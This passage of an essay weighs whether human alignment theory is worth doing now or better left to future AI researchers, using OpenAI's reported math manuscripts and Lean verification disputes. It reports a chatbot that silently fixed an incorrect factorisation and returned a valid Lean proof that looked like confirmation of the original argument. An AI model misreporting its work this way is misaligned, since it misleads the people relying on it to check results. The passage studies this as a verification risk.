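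Researchers also have the option of working on fast problems now and moving to theory if time turns out to be long, much as Dixit and Pindyck's firm waits to see the price. Suppose they wait three years, and the late start lowers their chance of success in the long case from 20% to 15%. The theory is then worth 0.4 × 15 = 6 points instead of 10.4, but they will have done three years of other work. Waiting would lose more if the theory consists of many steps that people have to take in order, or if nobody kept up the necessary skills, because there might then be no one able to make the move. Forethought warns that people can't always put off work for long timelines without losing something.

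### Would a clear problem statement be enough?

The 10 points in the example are the difference between an AI researcher that receives unfinished theory and one that starts from nothing. A clear statement of the problem might account for most of that difference. If the statement alone gives 8 of the 10 points and somebody has already written it, all further theory is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points in the short case, instead of 3.

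In some fields, later researchers can't replace early work, however capable they are. A commenter gives the example of ageing research, which depends on following people for decades. An AI system that arrives in ten years can't go back and collect that data. Theory is different, because a system that reasons well enough might reproduce ten years of human theorems in a week. That possibility reduces the value of proving them early.

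Mathematics offers some evidence that a short problem statement can be useful to others decades later. Quanta Magazine describes a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1981 about sets of "square-free" integers, which have no repeated prime factors. In October 2025, a mathematician named van Doorn left the first comment on the problem's web page, and a few weeks later he shared progress towards an answer. He hadn't used AI, but he had hurried because he expected it to overtake him.

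### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems. A much larger test came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company had posed about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

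If enough of the manuscripts are right, they are the best evidence so far that an AI system can complete theory that people have left unfinished. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the faults in an internal audit.

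Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

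The release doesn't give a reliable success rate. There is roughly one family of results for every eleven problems, but OpenAI chose what to publish, and one family can include several related results. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems that its model couldn't solve. That list would help theorists decide what to leave for AI by showing which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

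It is also unclear how much guidance the model had. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or run against what experts believed. If so, an AI doing research may need less direction from people than Nesov supposes, at least in mathematics.

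The dispute over OpenAI's first big result in September bears on the same question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether smooth solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. OpenAI announced a proof that they can break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, unfinished human work helped an AI system solve a famous problem, which supports Nesov. Otherwise, the model solved it without that help.

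Later in October, the company announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI says it has verified the disproof in Lean. This partly answers the worry about entrenched errors, because an AI system can overturn what its human predecessors assumed if the assumption is precise enough to disprove.

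### What a machine can check

Lean can check a proof without anyone having to trust the AI system that wrote it. That would resolve much of the doubt about using AI systems as researchers, but only for claims that somebody has stated formally, and only if the formal statement means what people think it means.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how translating a proof into Lean can change its meaning. They asked a chatbot to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof factorised the expression incorrectly. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, which a reader could wrongly take as confirmation of the original argument.

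Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, so the computer has checked a weaker claim than the one in the paper. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They argue that the Lean code confirms the final theorem but not the paper's route to it, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

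For Navier–Stokes, the mismatch may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians have a true theorem either way. A similar mismatch would matter more for a safety theorem. Suppose a paper says a system will keep its safety constraint through every update, but the Lean version holds only if each update is small. A developer who reads only the paper might rely on a guarantee that doesn't cover their system.

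People also have to understand a result before they can apply it. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts and couldn't make sense of the paper. A correct proof settles a conjecture even if it is unreadable, but people deciding whether to let a system update itself would get little use from a theory of stable aims they couldn't understand.

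The harder part of alignment theory is finding the right definitions before anything can be formalized in Lean. Nobody has formally conjectured that a neural network will keep the aims its overseers were satisfied with, because there is no agreed definition of a network's aims. A computer can check what follows from a definition, but not whether the definition captures what people meant. An AI doing this research could propose a definition, but people would have to judge it by argument, as they judge one another's. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss errors in hard-to-supervise work of this kind.

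OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory falls between the two. Physicists use the theory to describe how particles interact, and part of a famous problem is to show that it makes sense mathematically. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but Hindustan Times reports that the 1,147-page proof is still private while a committee of five physicists decides whether they believe it. AI may have taken the proof a long way, but people still have to work out whether it shows what they wanted to know.

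So the value of further human theory depends on whether the missing part is a proof or the right conjecture. Once somebody has stated a tiling conjecture precisely, a machine may soon be able to prove it in three hours, which would make another theorist's work on the proof less valuable. Finding the right conjecture would still matter. If an AI system received only Demski's 2024 model, in which self-modification never fails, it might settle every open question about the model, with a Lean proof for each, and developers would still learn little about systems whose updates can go wrong.
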